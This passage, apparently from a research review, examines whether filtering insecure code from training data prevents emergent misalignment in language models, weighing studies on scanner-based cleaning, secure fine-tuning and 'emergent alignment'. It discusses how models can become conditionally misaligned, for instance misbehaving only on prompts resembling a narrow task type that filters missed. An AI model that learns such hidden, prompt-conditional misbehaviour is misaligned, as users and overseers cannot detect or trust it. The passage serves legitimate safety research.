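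The recipe experiment suggests a further risk. After filtering, the remaining flaws might be concentrated in a few kinds of task, such as account management. If the surviving examples of other tasks were mostly sound, the model could learn to misbehave only on prompts that resemble account management. The standard questions might then miss a problem they would have detected without the filter. This is a guess, but it is easy to check, because the screener knows which types of task have the most unflagged code and can write test prompts about them.

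### What cleaner code data has achieved

Cleaning training data changes the code a model writes. *Quality In, Quality Out* provides the most direct test of this with a scanner. Its researchers fine-tuned a small DeepSeek-Coder model on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories. They then removed the 5% that Semgrep had flagged and another 0.8% with syntax errors, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. Each model wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions.

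Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on everything and 2.16% of those from the model trained on cleaned data. The cleaning did not noticeably harm the model's programming, since the two models solved 51% and 50% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. The second model still wrote some flagged code even though its training set contained none, presumably because it had already learned to write such code before fine-tuning.

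Most of the alerts had nothing to do with security. Many were for things like opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Judging by the study's breakdown of alerts by type, security alerts fell by 45%, from about 5,030 to 2,760, while alerts of all types fell by 69%. Filtering was therefore less effective against security problems than the headline figures suggest.

Semgrep also did both the filtering and the grading. In one example, a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number used MD5 before the cleaning and SHA-256 after it. Semgrep warns about MD5, so the second version counts as an improvement, but nothing in the request suggests that security depends on the hash. A lower flag rate doesn't establish that the code is safer, as with programs revised until their alerts disappear.

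Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, used a language model instead of a scanner to select secure training code. They generated programs for a range of coding scenarios and kept only those that a version of Llama 3, trained to recognise vulnerabilities, labelled not vulnerable. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on this set, and separately on CodeAlpaca, a public set of coding examples that nobody had reviewed for security. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher is better.

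| Fine-tuning data | Completing code securely, original tasks | Completing code securely, harder tasks | Repairing flaws | CyberSecEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| Code judged secure | 63.0 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 16.0 |
| Unreviewed code | 40.7 | 49.6 | 6.1 | 29.1 | 20.3 |

On code completion, the secure data helped a great deal and the unreviewed data hurt. Mou and colleagues conclude that code without a rigorous security review may make a model less secure. But on CyberSecEval, the one security benchmark they didn't build, the unreviewed data helped slightly more than the secure data did.

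The judge that selected the secure training code also graded the completions, and the training scenarios came from the same method that produced the harder tasks. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. A better test would be to filter CodeAlpaca itself and compare models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

Mou and colleagues found that some insecure code is useful in training. They added examples in which the model must identify or repair a vulnerable program, drawn from a collection of real C and C++ flaws. This raised the repair score from 24.5 to 32.9 and the CyberSecEval score from 26.3 to 35.4. A filter that scanned the user's code as well as the assistant's would delete many such examples, even though the assistant in them is doing what a developer would want.

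Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, report the largest improvement. They wrote secure programs by hand, checked them with CodeQL, and fine-tuned four models on them. They then used CodeQL to find weaknesses in the models' output and added up the severity scores. Fine-tuning reduced the total by 76% to 83% on average, depending on the model, and by 82% to 94% for Python alone.

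These figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new tasks, because the training programs were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios that the researchers used for testing. Prompting alone also cut the severity total for the same four models by 53% to 69% when Jahromi and colleagues had each model write its own instructions for secure coding and then follow them. For GPT-4.1 in Python, those instructions worked slightly better than fine-tuning.

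None of these three studies tested whether cleaner code data changes a model's behaviour outside programming, such as when a user asks for medical advice or how to make money quickly. Their models wrote code with fewer alerts or better security scores, but a model could improve on every measure in these studies and still be conditionally misaligned.

### Does secure code make a model safer in general?

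Naik and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured both code security and broader safety. They wanted to know whether emergent misalignment also works in reverse, so that training on secure code would make a model safer in general. They call this reverse effect emergent alignment.

The roughly 3,000 training examples all began with a malicious request, such as a demand for code with a particular vulnerability. The data had four versions. The assistant replied with secure code anyway in one and supplied the insecure code in another, and the other two added an educational explanation to each kind of reply. The researchers used each version to train an Amazon code model that had not yet had alignment training, then tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts for testing whether a model handles harmful requests safely.

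The models trained on secure replies did better on the safety tests than those trained on insecure replies. They also generated code with about 75% fewer vulnerabilities, as measured by commercial scanners, but became worse at following instructions.

This supports a link between code security and general safety, but it doesn't test filtering with a scanner. The secure replies taught the model not to do what a malicious user asked, which resembles ordinary training in refusing harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that the model would also resist other harmful requests. In the dataset that induces misalignment, however, users ask for ordinary code and the assistant gives them insecure code without telling them. The experiment also replaced insecure replies with secure ones, whereas a filter only deletes them.

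Disclosing the harm may not make insecure code safe to train on. Models trained on insecure replies with an educational explanation often scored worse for safety than those trained on the insecure replies alone. Naik and colleagues suspect that a warning after unsafe content may confuse the model or the language model that judges its answers. This result doesn't directly contradict the teaching control, where a legitimate request came before the code, because here the assistant disclosed the harm after a malicious request.

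The experiment was also small and tested only one model. The choice of model matters because the original effect varied between models and, according to Giordani, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Naik and colleagues list the reliability of their judge model, the accuracy of their scanners and the lack of human evaluation among the limitations. Their write-up is a blog post about a short conference presentation, and it leaves out many of the details a reader would need to check the results.

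### Flaws that nobody planted

Every example in the dataset that induces misalignment is insecure, while ordinary code includes a lot of sound code, and its flaws are mostly accidental. In the corpus from *Quality In, Quality Out*, Semgrep found security problems in about 1% of the functions. Scanners miss many flaws, so the true share is probably higher, but likely still far below 100%.

If misalignment comes from learning undisclosed malice, accidental flaws should be less dangerous. A programmer who usually writes sound code and sometimes forgets to check an input looks fallible, and a model is unlikely to learn anything worse from that. The similarity account is less reassuring, because it predicts which prompts will bring out bad behaviour but doesn't distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

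*SoK* tested whether models write vulnerable code after seeing real flaws in their prompts. For each of 200 C and C++ functions, covering 75 types of flaw, it showed six models either the vulnerable or the patched version before asking for new code. The models wrote vulnerable code only slightly more often after seeing the vulnerable version, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. But a single example in a prompt has much less influence than thousands of examples in training, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on the same functions.

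The same paper's experiment with models fine-tuned on online comments shows that training data without any code can affect code security. Bandit and Pylint reported 16% more problems in the models' programs after training on harmless comments and 34% more after training on toxic ones, while the programs worked at least as well as before. Some of the problems Pylint reports are ordinary errors, so these figures don't measure vulnerabilities alone. Still, a developer who scanned only the code in a training set would have missed the cause.

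A more direct experiment would use accidental flaws made by an ordinary model. Researchers could give the inducing dataset's requests to a trusted model, use security tests or expert reviewers to find the insecure answers, and fine-tune another model on only those answers. There should be plenty of them, since reviewers judged 14 of 15 ordinary answers vulnerable on the profile-page task in *SecDrift*. The main difference from the inducing dataset would be that nobody had selected for deliberate flaws.

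The result would matter for a dataset alarm as well as a filter, because the alarm's baseline is valid only if ordinary model-written code is safe to train on. If accidental flaws also caused misalignment, a dataset could match that baseline exactly and still be dangerous.
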